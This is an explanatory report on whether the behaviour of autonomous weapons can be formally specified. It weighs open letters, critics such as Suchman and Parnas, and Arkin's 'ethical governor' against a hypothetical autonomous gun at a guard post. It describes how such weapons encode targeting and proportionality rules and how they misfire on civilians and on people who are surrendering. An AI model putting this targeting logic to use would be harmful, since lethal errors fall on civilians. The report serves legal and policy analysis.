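# Can the behaviour of an autonomous weapon be formally specified? Situation assessment, the intentions of targets, and the feasibility claims of open letters

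## What the question asks, and where it came from

Once activated, an autonomous weapon selects and engages targets without further human intervention. Whereas a soldier with a rifle aims at a particular person, the people who field an autonomous weapon describe a kind of target beforehand and then switch the weapon on. This description, called the target profile, is the set of sensor readings that the weapon treats as a target, such as a radar signal on a certain frequency or the heat and outline of a tank. As A News explained in *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026), the operator may not know exactly what the weapon will strike, or when and where.

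Whoever writes the target profile has to settle in advance, in a form a computer can run, what a soldier would otherwise judge on the spot. There may be little to judge about a tank in open desert, but a soldier who meets a stranger on a path has much more to assess, including what the stranger means to do. Researchers disagree about whether that judgement can be expressed mathematically. Their disagreement bears on ongoing talks about these weapons, which states have held for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty. In November 2026 the states agreed to develop an instrument on the weapons within two years, though without a mandate to make it binding, as A News reported in *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026).

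The definition above is close to official usage. Christof Heyns, then a UN human rights investigator, used nearly the same words in his *Report of the Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions* (2013). The US Department of Defense directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which replaced a 2012 version, does too. Under the US definition, a weapon still counts as autonomous if an operator watches it and can override it. The *Rolling text* (2025), a negotiating draft from the UN's expert group on these weapons (the GGE on LAWS), adds that a weapon remains in the category even if a human set the parameters of its targets.

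Definitions this broad include many old weapons. Lundgren and Wood (2026), in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, count missile interceptors, anti-radiation missiles (which home in on radar transmitters) and even landmines. One line completely specifies a landmine's behaviour: detonate if and only if the load on the plate exceeds a set weight. An engineer can easily check whether a mine meets that specification, and a mine that does will kill soldiers and farmers alike. So under these definitions, it is clear that people can specify the behaviour of *some* autonomous weapons.

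The British Ministry of Defence went to the other extreme in 2017, when it reserved the word "autonomous" for systems "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction". Lundgren and Wood object that this strict definition let the ministry disclaim autonomous weapons while revealing little about the weapons it had. The definition would also prejudge this report's question, because it makes understanding part of the word's meaning. The hard cases lie between the mine and the British definition. They are weapons whose operators need them to distinguish between people whom the law treats differently.

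### A gun at a guard post

Take a gun on a motorised mount that guards an army post in a country at war. It has a camera, a thermal imager and a laser rangefinder, and its crew has set it to fire without asking them. At dusk a person walks towards the post carrying a long object. The person could be an enemy infantryman with a rifle, a farmer going home with a hoe, or a deserter who wants to hand over a rifle.

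The International Committee of the Red Cross wants states to prohibit such a gun because it targets people directly, and the expert group's 2025 draft advised states to restrict autonomous weapons to military objects. Neither proposal is binding law. The gun is therefore a fair test of what people can specify, whether or not it should be deployed.

A formal specification is a statement in mathematics or logic of what a system must and must not do, precise enough to check the system against it. Suppose that the army's own barracks lie between the compass bearings of 40 and 75 degrees. One rule for the gun would then be, for every moment *t*:

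fire(*t*) → bearing(*t*) < 40° or bearing(*t*) > 75°

In words, the specification is that if the gun fires, its barrel is pointing outside the arc where the barracks stand. Verification means showing that the system meets its specification. Here an engineer would prove, or check by going through every state of the control program, that the program never orders the gun to fire while the barrel is inside the arc. Verification doesn't show that the specification is right. If a surveyor measured the arc wrongly, the proof still holds and the gun can still hit the barracks.

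A rule about people looks much the same on paper. For every person *x* and moment *t*:

fire at *x*(*t*) → combatant(*x*, *t*) or fighting-civilian(*x*, *t*)

"Combatant" and "fighting-civilian" are predicates, the logician's word for properties that are true or false of a thing. The formula for the rule is short and well formed. But while a sensor on the mount measures the bearing of the barrel, no sensor measures whether someone is a combatant. Until somebody supplies a procedure for getting from camera images to the predicates, the gun can't apply the rule. Writing the rule and supplying the predicates are separate jobs, and a person can think the rule is easy to write but the predicates are out of reach.

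Supplying the predicates requires situation assessment, which means working out from sensor data and background knowledge what is present, how the parts relate and what is likely to happen next. The sensors at the post might register a warm, upright shape 150 metres away, approaching at walking pace. The background knowledge might be that the path leads down from some fields, that it is harvest time, and that farmers usually pass at this hour. Together, these suggest someone who will walk past the post and on to the village. If instead the army had cleared the village last week and the enemy had attacked at dusk on each of the past two days, the same sensor data would suggest something else.

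An intention is what an agent is trying to bring about, as distinct from its movements and abilities. A driver who slows down before a junction may intend to turn, park or let a passenger out, and for the first few seconds the car moves the same way in each case. At the post, the infantryman and the deserter make the same movement, walking towards the gun, and have the same ability, since each holds a loaded rifle. Armed forces use a narrower term, hostile intent, for a threat of imminent attack inferred before any attack takes place. The term appears in rules of engagement, which are a military's own orders on when its members may use force and are often stricter than the law.

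### What the law requires before the gun may fire

International humanitarian law, or the law of war, governs conduct in armed conflict. It binds states, parties to a conflict and individuals, but not machines, as the GGE on LAWS noted in its draft. Strictly speaking, then, the gun can't obey or break the law. The legal issue is whether a commander can switch it on and still comply with the law. Three rules matter most, and the draft would permit the use of autonomous weapons only in accordance with them.

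Distinction is the duty to attack only combatants, civilians while they are taking a direct part in hostilities, and military objectives such as an ammunition store. An enemy soldier is generally a lawful target whether or not he means to attack at that moment, unless he is surrendering or too badly wounded to fight.

Proportionality bans attacks whose expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the anticipated military advantage. It places little restriction on attacking an enemy soldier who stands alone in a field, but a great deal if a family is walking behind him. Many readers wrongly take the word to mean that a force must answer an attack with no more violence than it received.

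The duty to take precautions in attack requires feasible steps to protect civilians. At the guard post, that could mean waiting for a clearer view, calling out a warning, or holding fire if the figure on the path turns out to be a farmer.

Before the gun could lawfully fire, then, someone or some program would have to establish:

- **What the object is.** A rifle is evidence that its carrier is a fighter, though not proof, since in many places farmers own rifles and soldiers dig with spades.
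- **Who the person is:** an enemy soldier, one of the army's own men coming back late, a civilian.
- **What they mean to do.** For a civilian, this helps to decide whether they are taking part in the fighting at all. For an enemy soldier, it decides whether he is attacking or giving himself up.
- **Who else is near,** and how likely a burst of fire is to hit them.

Identifying the object and identifying the person depend on each other. If the blurred object is a hoe, the person is probably a farmer, and vice versa. An assessor who is unsure of both has to judge them together, and a mistake about one carries over into the other.

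### Two meanings of "written mathematically"

People who argue about whether an assessment like this can be "written mathematically" often mean different things by those words, and much of the dispute depends on which meaning they use.

In the narrow sense, to write something mathematically is to state it explicitly, in a form people can read and check. One such rule might be to treat the long object as a rifle if it measures between 70 and 120 centimetres, is mostly metal, and has a grip below its main axis. An officer who has never programmed anything can read that rule, point out that it will miss a rifle wrapped in a blanket and may mistake some power tools for rifles, and ask for a change. She can also check afterwards whether the gun followed it.

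In the wide sense, anything a computer can calculate counts, meaning any procedure that turns inputs into outputs by definite steps. This includes learned models, which are programs whose behaviour engineers fit to examples instead of writing out as rules. To make one for the long object, engineers would collect many thousands of pictures and label each "rifle" or "not a rifle". These labels are the ground truth, the correct answers that people use to train or score a classifier. A training procedure then adjusts the model's internal numbers, its weights *w*, until the output *f*<sub>*w*</sub>(picture), a number between 0 and 1, agrees with the labels as often as possible. Every step from pixels to output is arithmetic, but there may be millions of weights, and nobody can find a definition of a rifle by reading them.

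Read broadly, the claim that nobody can write a weapon's assessment mathematically is false once somebody builds a weapon whose computer makes one. It may still be unclear whether the assessment is any good, and whether anyone has the ground truth to check it. A person who was present can label a photograph "rifle", but it's much less obvious who could label the figure on the path "meant to attack", especially if the gun fired before he did anything.

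A working machine does not refute the claim, taken narrowly. A learned model determines what the gun does, while a specification is supposed to state what the gun should do. Engineers can't derive the specification from the model, because any program conforms perfectly to a description of itself. Testing the model on labelled pictures it has not seen is very useful, but it gives them only a score on a sample of cases, whereas a proof about the firing arc covers every state of the control program.

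A learned model in this sense finishes learning before deployment. The expert group's 2025 draft asked states to ensure that no weapon can significantly modify its own mission parameters without human intervention, including through real-time machine learning. Lundgren and Wood think that a weapon that kept learning in the field and could alter its own program would almost certainly be impossible to test and verify to the standard required for lawful use.

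The decision about how much readability to require is also political. The expert group finished its work in September 2026, and Human Rights Watch, in *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026), complained that the final report no longer referred to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. The report did keep the principle that compliance with international law requires human control and judgement.

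### The open letters

Most people who have heard that autonomous weapons are close, or could never be lawful, heard it through open letters from scientists and businesspeople. Three of these letters are relevant here.

The International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC), an association of academics, issued the 2013 call, *The Scientists’ Call* (2012). The web post is dated November 2012, but the press release came out in October 2013. More than 270 engineers, roboticists and computing experts from 37 countries signed it. They wanted a ban on weapons that decide autonomously to use force. Their case was partly moral, about human responsibility, and partly technical. They saw no clear scientific evidence that robot weapons had, or were likely to have in the foreseeable future, the means for "accurate target identification, situational awareness or decisions regarding the proportional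 use of force". They thought this lack especially serious where battlefields have no clear boundaries and fighters are hard to tell from civilians.

The Future of Life Institute's *Autonomous Weapons Open Letter* (2015) came from AI and robotics researchers, who announced it on 28 July at their field's main international conference, held that year in Buenos Aires. The institute, a non-profit, hosts the letter on its website. The letter's key claim was that AI had reached a point where the deployment of autonomous weapons was "practically if not legally — feasible within years, not decades". The signatories gave the example of armed quadcopters that search for and eliminate "people meeting certain pre-defined criteria". They did not count cruise missiles, or drones for which humans make all the targeting decisions, as autonomous weapons. They mainly feared an arms race that would make such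 weapons cheap and common, and they asked for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons "beyond meaningful human control". A copy circulated by the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots (2015) gives an early count of 2,981 researchers in AI and robotics and 17,190 other signatories, and the total has since passed 34,000. The researchers included Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard textbook on AI. Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk also signed.

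*An Open Letter to the United Nations Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons* (2017) came from company founders, again including Musk, along with Mustafa Suleyman of DeepMind and Yoshua Bengio of Element AI. They addressed it to the states that are party to the treaty and released it on the day the new expert group should have met for the first time. The UN had cancelled the meeting because a few states had not paid their contributions. The founders wrote that lethal autonomous weapons "threaten to become the third revolution in warfare", after gunpowder and nuclear arms, as the 2015 signatories had also said. They gave no estimate of when the weapons would arrive beyond "We do not have long to act". They asked the states to find some way to prevent an arms race and protect civilians, but did not name a ban.

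The computer scientist Ganascia, the aerospace researcher Tessier and the philosopher Powers then challenged the 2015 letter in *On the Autonomy and Threat of "Killer Robots"* (2018). They argued that using a weapon depends on assessing the situation, that this assessment "seems difficult to formulate mathematically", and that it was therefore far from obvious that autonomous weapons were feasible in the near future.

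## The view that the assessment resists mathematical statement

Ganascia and colleagues use the term "index" for a target that a soldier aims at, because the gunsight singles it out without anyone having to describe it. In an autonomous weapon, the target is instead an abstract symbol defined by a rule written beforehand, so "that man there" becomes "any man who is such and such".

On this view, a weapon that could recognise complex targets in complex surroundings would need a formal description of the possible states of its environment, the things in it that matter and the actions open to the weapon, even though no situation is standard. The weapon would have to recognise those states and things from sensor data and check every action it computed against three principles of the law of war: humanity (causing no unnecessary harm), distinction and proportionality.

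The people who may come down the path are harder to specify than the firing arc at the guard post. The arc needs a single variable, the bearing of the barrel, and the engineer knows every value it can take. To describe the people, she needs a list of the kinds of person and errand that matter, and that list has no natural end. After the infantryman, the farmer and the deserter, she would have to add the farmer returning a borrowed rifle, the boy the enemy has sent to find out whether the gun fires, and the wounded soldier using his rifle as a crutch. A program with only the first three categories will put anyone else into whichever fits best. The legal check then runs on the wrong label and can permit a shot at the wounded man even though its logic is sound.

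Most weapons in service in 2018 used software that matched sensor signals against a database of signatures. This method suits large objects such as radars, tanks and airbases, but the software could not assess what surrounded them, including civilians. The roboticist Noel Sharkey and the anthropologist Lucy Suchman had already given an example in *Wishful Mnemonics and Autonomous Killing Machines* (2013). The Harpy, an Israeli munition, loiters in the air until it detects a radar signal, looks the signal up in a database and attacks the radar if it isn't friendly. It doesn't check whether the radar is on an anti-aircraft station or on the roof of a hospital. With most weapons, people make that judgement before or during the mission, and Ganascia and his co-authors wrote that their process of judging "seems difficult to formulate mathematically".

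They also complained that the 2015 letter's example, quadcopters hunting people who meet "certain pre-defined criteria", left the criteria blank. To take the example seriously, somebody would have to spell them out and ask whether a machine could sort cases under them with less uncertainty than a human. Their own two specimens show how much depends on the choice. One is "target is moving", which requires no AI. An engineer could write it as

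moving(*x*) ↔ | position(*x*, *t* + 1) − position(*x*, *t*) | > *d*

where *d* is a distance large enough to rule out sensor noise. The other is "target looks like this sketch and attempts to hide". A person who drops behind a wall may be hiding, tying a bootlace or sheltering from shellfire. To hide is to move so that some observer won't see you, and to do it for that reason, so a definition has to mention what the person wants and where they think the observer is. No sensor measures either. Even a perfect detector of hiding would settle little, because civilians hide from guns too.

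Most of the paper claims only that stating the assessment mathematically "seems difficult", not that it is impossible. The paper says that neither distinction nor proportionality can be "easily formalized", and that there is no obvious way to get concrete criteria out of such abstract concepts. It expects the formal problems to delay the weapons "(perhaps indefinitely)". This is enough to support its objection to the letter, that early feasibility was not obvious, but it does not rule out that somebody will manage the formulation later.

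The argument also has a gap, because only a lawful weapon needs the legal check. A quadcopter without the check still selects and engages targets by itself, and the letter's signatories were worried about terrorists and warlords, who would be unlikely to insist on it. Ganascia and his co-authors partly concede this when they remark that people who wage dirty wars may not care much about precision.

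### Photographs of children with guns

In one passage they do argue that a task is impossible for a machine. If people cannot tell from photographs which children are soldiers and which are playing at war, they write, it is an illusion to hope that a machine will learn the difference from the same photographs.

As a point about information, this is sound. Suppose that one in ten of the children photographed with guns in some district is a soldier, and that a particular picture is equally likely to show a soldier or a child at play, with probability *q* in each case. Then by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence,

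P(soldier | picture) = 0.1*q* / (0.1*q* + 0.9*q*) = 0.1

The *q* cancels, so the probability remains one in ten, the same as before anyone looked at the picture. No procedure can improve on that estimate using the picture alone, whether a computer or an officer carries it out.

But the limit applies equally to the officer and the machine, so it gives no reason to prefer the officer. He does better only if he has information besides the picture. A sentry can wait, call out, or ask a villager whose child that is, and an army could in principle connect some of these sources of information to a gun. The example therefore shows that a camera may provide too little information, but not that the assessment can't be stated mathematically, since a person with too little information can't make the assessment either.

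The example also does not cover cases that people can tell apart, such as a uniformed soldier firing at the post. And people's failure to identify the child soldiers suggests, but does not prove, that the information is missing. A model might detect a cue that people overlook, provided that somebody had found out by other means which children really were soldiers.

The paper then asks whether algorithms will recognise a particular face, an enemy uniform, a person carrying a gun, a member of a certain group, or a citizen of a certain country, whose passport a device would have to read remotely. It states, "It will be impossible to build a training set." This can't be true of the whole list. Anyone with a camera, some volunteers and a few rifles can start a set of pictures of people carrying guns. Group membership is much harder because a picture may not show it, and a labeller would have to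 rely on records or informants. The claim is strongest for a person's intentions, but the paper does not separate that case from the easy ones.

### What the rules leave out

In April 2016 Suchman, who had been a researcher at Xerox's Palo Alto laboratory for twenty years, briefed a UN meeting of experts in Geneva. *Situational awareness and adherence to the principle of distinction* (Suchman, 2016) maintains that every military rule relies on an unstated ability to see whether the rule applies to the situation at hand. The argument doesn't depend on bad photographs or hard cases.

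A standing order might allow sentries to fire only on people who show hostile intent, without specifying what counts as showing it. An officer could add that pointing a weapon at the post counts. Sentries would still have to decide whether a man who swings a rifle off his shoulder to hand it over has pointed it at the post, and a further rule about that would raise its own questions. Sentries settle such cases through training and experience rather than by reaching a final rule.

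Suchman regards this looseness as a strength and calls it "strategic vagueness". Commanders can't foresee the conditions of a fight, so they issue orders that soldiers can adapt to what they find. A program's designers, however, must state unambiguously the conditions under which it will act, so she argues that a "rule" in the army and a "rule" in AI are different kinds of thing. She concludes that the law of war presupposes capacities that it does not, and cannot, fully specify.

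Software engineering offers her some support. In the 1980s many AI researchers built programs by asking experts for their rules of thumb and encoding the answers. Parnas (1985), in *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems*, reported that rules collected this way are inconsistent, incomplete and inaccurate. The programmers add another rule whenever they meet a case that the old ones don't handle, and usually end up with a program whose behaviour is poorly understood and hard to predict. An army might have the same problems if it built a weapon's rules by asking its best sentries how they tell farmers from fighters.

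Her main example is the word "civilian". The 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions defines a civilian, in essence, as a person who is not a combatant. Sharkey had made the same complaint in *The evitability of autonomous robot warfare*. A computer can run any procedure that people can write in a programming language, but he objected that there is no adequate definition of a civilian to translate into code.

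A negative definition isn't a defect in itself. In logic it is perfectly usable:

civilian(*x*) ↔ not combatant(*x*)

A program that could identify combatants could identify civilians by elimination. The objection therefore depends on combatants also having no recognisable marks, which is often the case. A program can look for the uniforms of an army, but if fighters wear ordinary clothes, it would have to detect membership of an armed group, which a camera can't see. Civilians who join in the fighting would have to be identified by their conduct.

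Sharkey and Suchman restated the point with three other academics in *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Amoroso, Sauer, Sharkey and colleagues, 2018), a report for a German foundation. They wrote that a clear specification of "civilian-ness" does not exist. Distinction depends on what soldiers call situational awareness, a broad form of situation assessment that includes politics, culture and the local economy as well as the military facts. The five limited their claim to the foreseeable future and admitted that people can also find the distinction extremely difficult.

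An enemy makes the assessment harder to specify, because opponents work "hard and ingeniously", in Suchman's phrase, to find out what the other side assumes about them and to defeat those assumptions. If the gun at the post spares people who carry hoes, the enemy will sooner or later send men with hoes. The trick would fool a sentry too, but probably only once, whereas the gun would keep applying its rule until somebody noticed and rewrote it.

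These arguments make a good case that nobody can put a sentry's competence into a readable set of rules. They show that a machine couldn't have that competence only if machines can do nothing except what somebody has spelt out, which learned models put in doubt. Suchman objects in a footnote that these models still depend on data in a specified format and can't draw on an open-ended range of input. The objection has some force, since a model that receives only camera footage has no way to receive the news that the village has a wedding tonight. But a sentry who arrived yesterday may not know about the wedding either, and a footnote is weak support for so broad a conclusion. If "written mathematically" is taken in the narrow sense, her argument would hold even if such a model succeeded.

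Suchman's claim that AI had made no progress at all in implementing situational awareness for unpredictable surroundings was an assessment of the field in April 2016, so it isn't evidence about anything engineers have built since. She also wrote that human-level discrimination "would appear to be computationally intractable", where her 2013 article with Sharkey had said "may prove". Computer scientists normally call a problem intractable when the computing time it needs grows out of all proportion to its size, and they support the label with a mathematical argument. Neither text contains such an argument, so the word expresses a strong expectation. Elsewhere she called reliable distinction by machines "at best an unsolved problem" and presented the stronger claim, that nobody can solve it, as her own position.

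### Proofs about the wrong thing

Parnas, whom Suchman cites, was writing about nuclear missiles. In June 1985 he resigned from a panel that advised the Strategic Defense Initiative, President Reagan's programme to shoot down Soviet missiles in flight. He attached to his resignation eight short essays arguing that the programme's software could never be trustworthy. He did not oppose military work, and had spent more than eight years on software for military aircraft.

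One of the essays is about whether mathematical proof could make the software reliable. The programs whose proofs he had seen were all well under 500 lines, a tiny fraction of what the defence would need. He thought a bigger problem than size was that the engineers had no specification they could trust to prove the program against, and any they wrote might be "wrong or incomplete".

Nobody can write software to aim and fire weapons without assumptions about the targets, such as how they move and how they look to a sensor. Programmers use these assumptions to choose how the system recognises targets, how often it samples its sensors and how it filters out noise. But the Soviet Union could change some of the targets' characteristics on the day of the attack. The system also had to tell warheads from decoys, and Parnas doubted that any human expert could do that reliably, which left the programmers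 without a human method to copy.

In October 1960 an American early-warning radar in Greenland picked up the rising moon, and the system reported a missile attack. Smith (1985), in *The Limits of Correctness*, a paper for a symposium on accidental nuclear war, considered what proving that system correct would have meant. If the specification had left out the moon, a valid proof would not have prevented the false alarm.

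Suchman credits Parnas with distinguishing a system's correct execution of its specification from its ability to judge when the specification applies. The second half of that distinction is her wording, and it changes the problem slightly. Parnas was concerned that engineers can't be sure they have written down the right requirements, while Suchman is concerned with how a machine in the field decides whether the requirements cover a particular case. At the guard post, the surveyor's error about the barracks is a failure of the kind Parnas described. When the gun treats a deserter as an attacker, the rule about combatants may be exactly what its writers wanted, but the gun misapplies it.

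Parnas's conclusions apply only partly to smaller weapons. He gave two main reasons for pessimism: the enemy could change, and nobody could test the system under realistic conditions before the one war in which it had to work. The first reason still holds, since an enemy on foot can change too. The second is weaker. Parnas thought that programmers make software reliable by trial and error, over long experience with similar systems, and an army with hundreds of guns at hundreds of posts would gain such experience. Suchman denies that trial and error is possible for complex weapons with deadly consequences. It would be more exact to say that it is possible, but that early versions would harm the people they misjudged.

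### Weighing lives against advantage

Proportionality would be difficult to judge even if a weapon could identify everybody in sight. Sharkey and Suchman divide it into an easy problem, which is to keep civilian harm low by choosing a suitable munition and aiming it well, and a hard one, which is to decide whether to use force at all.

Suppose that an army wants to destroy an ammunition store at the edge of a village. It has three munitions, each with a nine in ten chance of destroying the store, and its planners expect them to kill eight, three and one civilians respectively. The easy problem is a piece of arithmetic, with the third munition as the answer. (The estimates of eight, three and one may be very hard to come by, but that is a matter of data.) The planners must then ask whether one civilian death is excessive for this store. They could write the condition as

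*H* ≤ *k* × *A*

where *H* is the expected civilian harm, *A* is the military advantage and *k* says how much harm a unit of advantage can justify. The line is easy to write and almost empty. Advantage has no agreed unit. It depends on whether the shells are for tomorrow's offensive or have lain there rusting for years, and on whether a death in the village would turn its people against the army. As for *k*, no measurement supplies it. Sharkey and Suchman call this a qualitative judgement, want accountable commanders to make it, and regard the list of relevant questions as open-ended.

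The 2018 paper by Ganascia and his colleagues also counts proportionality among the things that resist formal statement, though in one place it makes the common mistake of measuring the response against the attack. The mistake does not weaken the argument, because the correct comparison, between civilian lives and military gain, is harder to make than one between two acts of violence.

The usual legal standard is whether a "reasonable military commander" would have launched the attack. Human Rights Watch's *Making the Case* (2016) argues that this standard applies to conditions at the moment of the strike, and that a programmer who fixes the weights months earlier can't foresee all of them. It also argues that a commander who deploys the weapon has to rely on the manufacturer's predictions.

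These arguments are strong against a general formula for proportionality but weaker against a cautious substitute. An officer could set a weapon not to fire if any civilian harm is expected, which sets *k* to zero and makes the weighing unnecessary. Such a weapon would not fire in many cases where the law allows an attack, and it would still have to recognise civilians to meet the requirement of distinction.

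### Gauging what someone means to do

The same Human Rights Watch publication, written with Harvard Law School's human rights clinic, contains the best-known version of the argument from intention. It argues that telling an active fighter from a civilian, or from a wounded or surrendering soldier, requires a "qualitative ability to gauge human intention" as well as good sensors. People do this by interpreting tone of voice, facial expression and body language in a specific setting. According to the organisation, they can do so because they identify with other human beings, which machines can't do, and a machine's makers must program it in advance.

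Human Rights Watch's *A Hazard to Human Rights* (2025) extends the remark about programming, made nine years earlier, to systems that developers have trained. It argues that when fighters discard their uniforms, recognising their intentions becomes crucial to telling them from civilians, and that autonomous weapons would lack the emotions and cultural knowledge this requires. The organisation expects the technology to get better at processing complex information but finds it "implausible" that such weapons could ever do what the right to life demands, in peace or in war.

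The absence of uniforms does not quite show that a weapon must assess intentions. An enemy soldier out of uniform generally remains a lawful target whatever he intends, so a weapon would have to establish that he belongs to the enemy's forces. Intention matters most for civilians. A man digging at the roadside may be burying a bomb or mending a drain, and for some minutes the digging looks the same.

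The cues on the list also depend on being close to the person being assessed. A soldier at a checkpoint can hear a driver's voice and see his face. The sentry at the guard post, looking at a shape 150 metres away in the dusk, can do neither, and a howitzer crew has even less to go on. At those distances people judge by movement, place, time and what they know of the district. The argument is therefore more persuasive about checkpoints, patrols and crowds than about long-range weapons, because human operators at that range also lack these cues.

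It is also unclear whether reading an intention requires fellow feeling. A herdsman who has watched many bulls can often see that one is about to charge without sharing its state of mind. Sympathy may be a good way to understand what people intend, but Human Rights Watch's argument depends on no other way being good enough. That is a claim about psychology, which nobody can settle by reflecting on what machines are.

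The organisation's argument is stronger for the tools armies already use to help choose targets. Some locate people by their mobile phones, although signals from phone masts don't give an exact position or establish who is holding the phone. Others search a population for people who share characteristics with known targets. In both cases the software computes something definite, but uses it as a proxy for the legal criterion.

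The 2025 publication also raises the possibility, absent from the 2016 one, that people behave differently in front of a machine. The passage is about policing but applies equally well to the guard post. People might not know how they are expected to act, and the machine might classify their fear or anxiety as a threat. If so, engineers couldn't specify the difference between farmers and attackers simply by studying how each approaches a human sentry, because a farmer who knows that the gun is autonomous may approach it differently.

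## The view that the legal rules can be written as constraints

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, proposed translating the law's prohibitions into logic, since they already exist as text. A program placed between a robot's targeting software and its weapon would then block any shot that broke a rule. Arkin took the idea to the US Army Research Office in 2006, according to Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, which reported that it was unclear when or whether the Defense Department planned to use the system.

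Arkin was "convinced that [robots] can perform more ethically than human soldiers", though he didn't expect perfect conduct from them. *Governing Lethal Behavior*, a set of course slides (Briggs, 2010), reproduces this line from his 2009 book. One of Arkin's reasons for thinking robots could do better was that a robot has no drive to preserve itself and so can risk waiting.

He named the blocking program the ethical governor, after the device that keeps a steam engine's speed within bounds. Other software proposes an action, and the governor, which doesn't choose targets itself, either allows the action or replaces it with doing nothing.

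### What the governor checks

Let *P* be the set of everything the robot could do. Some of those responses are lethal, and only some of the lethal ones are permitted:

*P*<sub>permitted</sub> ⊆ *P*<sub>lethal</sub> ⊆ *P*

The governor's job is to ensure that the robot never carries out a response that is in *P*<sub>lethal</sub> but outside *P*<sub>permitted</sub>. Nobody could list the permitted responses in advance for every situation, so the governor tests each proposed response as it arrives, using two sets of constraints. The prohibitions, *C*<sub>F</sub>, come from the law of war and from the rules of engagement. The obligations, *C*<sub>O</sub>, come only from the rules of engagement, since it is a soldier's orders that tell him to attack. For a lethal response *ρ* in a situation *s*, the test is:

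permit(*ρ*, *s*) ↔ (every *c* in *C*<sub>F</sub> is false) and (at least one *c* in *C*<sub>O</sub> is true)

The robot may fire only if the shot violates no prohibition and an order calls for it. Without such an order, it holds its fire even where the law would allow it to shoot.

The legal prohibitions sit in a long-term store that nobody can alter without two-key permission, while staff load the rules of engagement afresh for each mission. Every constraint carries a description in plain English beside its logical form, so the operator can find out which rule stopped a shot. This is mathematical writing in the narrow sense, because an officer could read the rules and object to them. The rule that protects cultural property, for example, forbids a shot whenever the following is true:

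TargetDiscriminated and TargetNearCulturalLandmark

"Discriminated" here means that the robot has identified the target with enough certainty. The robot's perception software reports each thing it detects as a pair (*p*, *λ*), where *p* is a class such as "combatant" and *λ* is a degree of certainty. Planners set a threshold *τ* for each class before the mission. If *λ* is below *τ*, the robot must not fire, but it may manoeuvre to get a better view.

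Arkin and two colleagues built a prototype and tested it on a simulated unmanned aircraft. They set the aircraft's controller to attack every enemy it identified, so only the governor could prevent an attack. In one scenario, the aircraft finds enemy soldiers at a funeral inside a "kill zone", where its orders allow attacks. The perception software reports that the target is identified, is in the zone, is a group of soldiers, and is close to a cultural landmark, which is how the programmers had classed the cemetery. The prohibition therefore applies, and the governor cancels the attack.

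If a shot passes this test, the governor turns to proportionality:

1. It takes the weapon most likely to destroy the target.
2. It goes through the positions from which that weapon would work and discards any that would break a prohibition, for instance by damaging a hospital.
3. For each remaining position it estimates the deaths and the damage to buildings, and it keeps the position with the lowest total.
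4. It compares that total with what the target's importance allows. If the harm is acceptable, the robot fires. Otherwise the governor moves to the next most effective weapon and starts again, and if it runs out of weapons, there is no attack.

The comparison in the last step uses a table. Planners rate the military necessity of a target from 1 to 5. A rating of 1 justifies no collateral damage, 2 justifies a low level, 3 and 4 a medium level, and 5 a high level. Arkin's group invented these entries for the demonstration and described them as hypothetical.

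In a second scenario, an enemy convoy has stopped between a hospital, a full apartment building and a parked taxi. The governor finds a place to drop a 500-pound bomb where it would spare both buildings but might kill the people in the taxi. The convoy's rating is 2, so the governor allows the attack.

The order of the steps matters here. In the group's made-up figures, the bomb has a 90 per cent chance of destroying a small convoy and endangers civilians within 2,000 feet. A Hellfire missile has a 20 per cent chance and endangers civilians within 20 feet. The aircraft carried four of them, and if the four shots were independent, the chance that at least one would succeed is

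1 − 0.8<sup>4</sup> ≈ 0.59

Some commanders would prefer a 59 per cent chance of success with the taxi probably unharmed to a 90 per cent chance with its passengers dead. The governor never compares these options, because it considers the most effective weapons first and stops at the first one whose harm is acceptable. Ranking weapons this way builds a moral choice into the program.

The procedure does show that a computer can run a proportionality test. It uses a search to solve what Sharkey and Suchman called the easy problem, keeping harm low. For their hard problem, it relies on a table that people fill in beforehand. The target's rating and the harm that each rating justifies are *A* and *k* in the last section's inequality, and officers and lawyers disagree about both.

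### The gun at the guard post, with a governor

Suppose that the army fits a governor to the gun at the guard post and sets the threshold for "combatant" at 0.9. The rules of engagement oblige the gun to engage armed enemy soldiers within 200 metres. The prohibitions cover the arc where the barracks stand, anyone who is surrendering or badly wounded, and any shot likely to hit a civilian. Here is what happens to four people who come down the path alone, outside the arc:

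| Who comes | What perception reports | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Infantryman with a rifle | combatant, 0.95 | The gun fires, as intended |
| Farmer whose hoe looks like a hoe | combatant, 0.40 | The gun holds fire |
| Farmer whose hoe looks like a rifle | combatant, 0.95 | The gun fires on a civilian |
| Deserter holding his rifle over his head by the barrel | combatant, 0.95; no report of surrender | The gun fires on a man who is surrendering |

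The logic works correctly in all four cases. In the third, it receives a wrong value. In the fourth, the prohibition on shooting people who surrender is correctly written in the governor's memory, but nothing in the perception software can set its condition to true.

This is the main objection to Arkin's approach. The governor takes predicates such as "is a combatant" as given and reasons from them, so the hard part of the problem lies outside it. *Wishful Mnemonics and Autonomous Killing Machines* supplies a neat way of seeing this, although Sharkey and Suchman use it mainly to criticise Arkin's vocabulary. They borrow from the computer scientist Drew McDermott, who complained that AI researchers give parts of their programs names like "UNDERSTAND" and then believe the names. He suggested calling such a part "G0034" and checking whether it still seemed to understand anything. Renamed in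 this way, the rule about cultural property forbids a shot whenever

G0034 and G0035

is true. The governor runs exactly as before, and it is now obvious that it contains no information about cemeteries.

Arkin's group openly assumed that robots would one day be able to tell targets apart accurately, with a measure of their own uncertainty. The group hadn't finished translating the law either. *Ethics of Autonomous Military Robots* (Schneier, 2008) quotes a list of "daunting problems remaining" from one of Arkin's reports, which begins with turning international protocols and battlefield ethics into a form that machines can use.

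His examples avoid some of the difficulty. Left Foot Forward (2010), a British political blog, pointed out that most of them take place in designated kill zones, such as the demilitarised zone between the two Koreas or a village that the army has warned with leaflets, where the planners assume that anyone who enters is an enemy soldier. In effect, the planners have replaced the predicate with a location:

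inZone(*x*) → combatant(*x*)

A sensor can measure the left-hand side of the formula, but whether the formula is true depends on who walks into the zone. Villagers who can't read the leaflet or have nowhere else to go will make it false.

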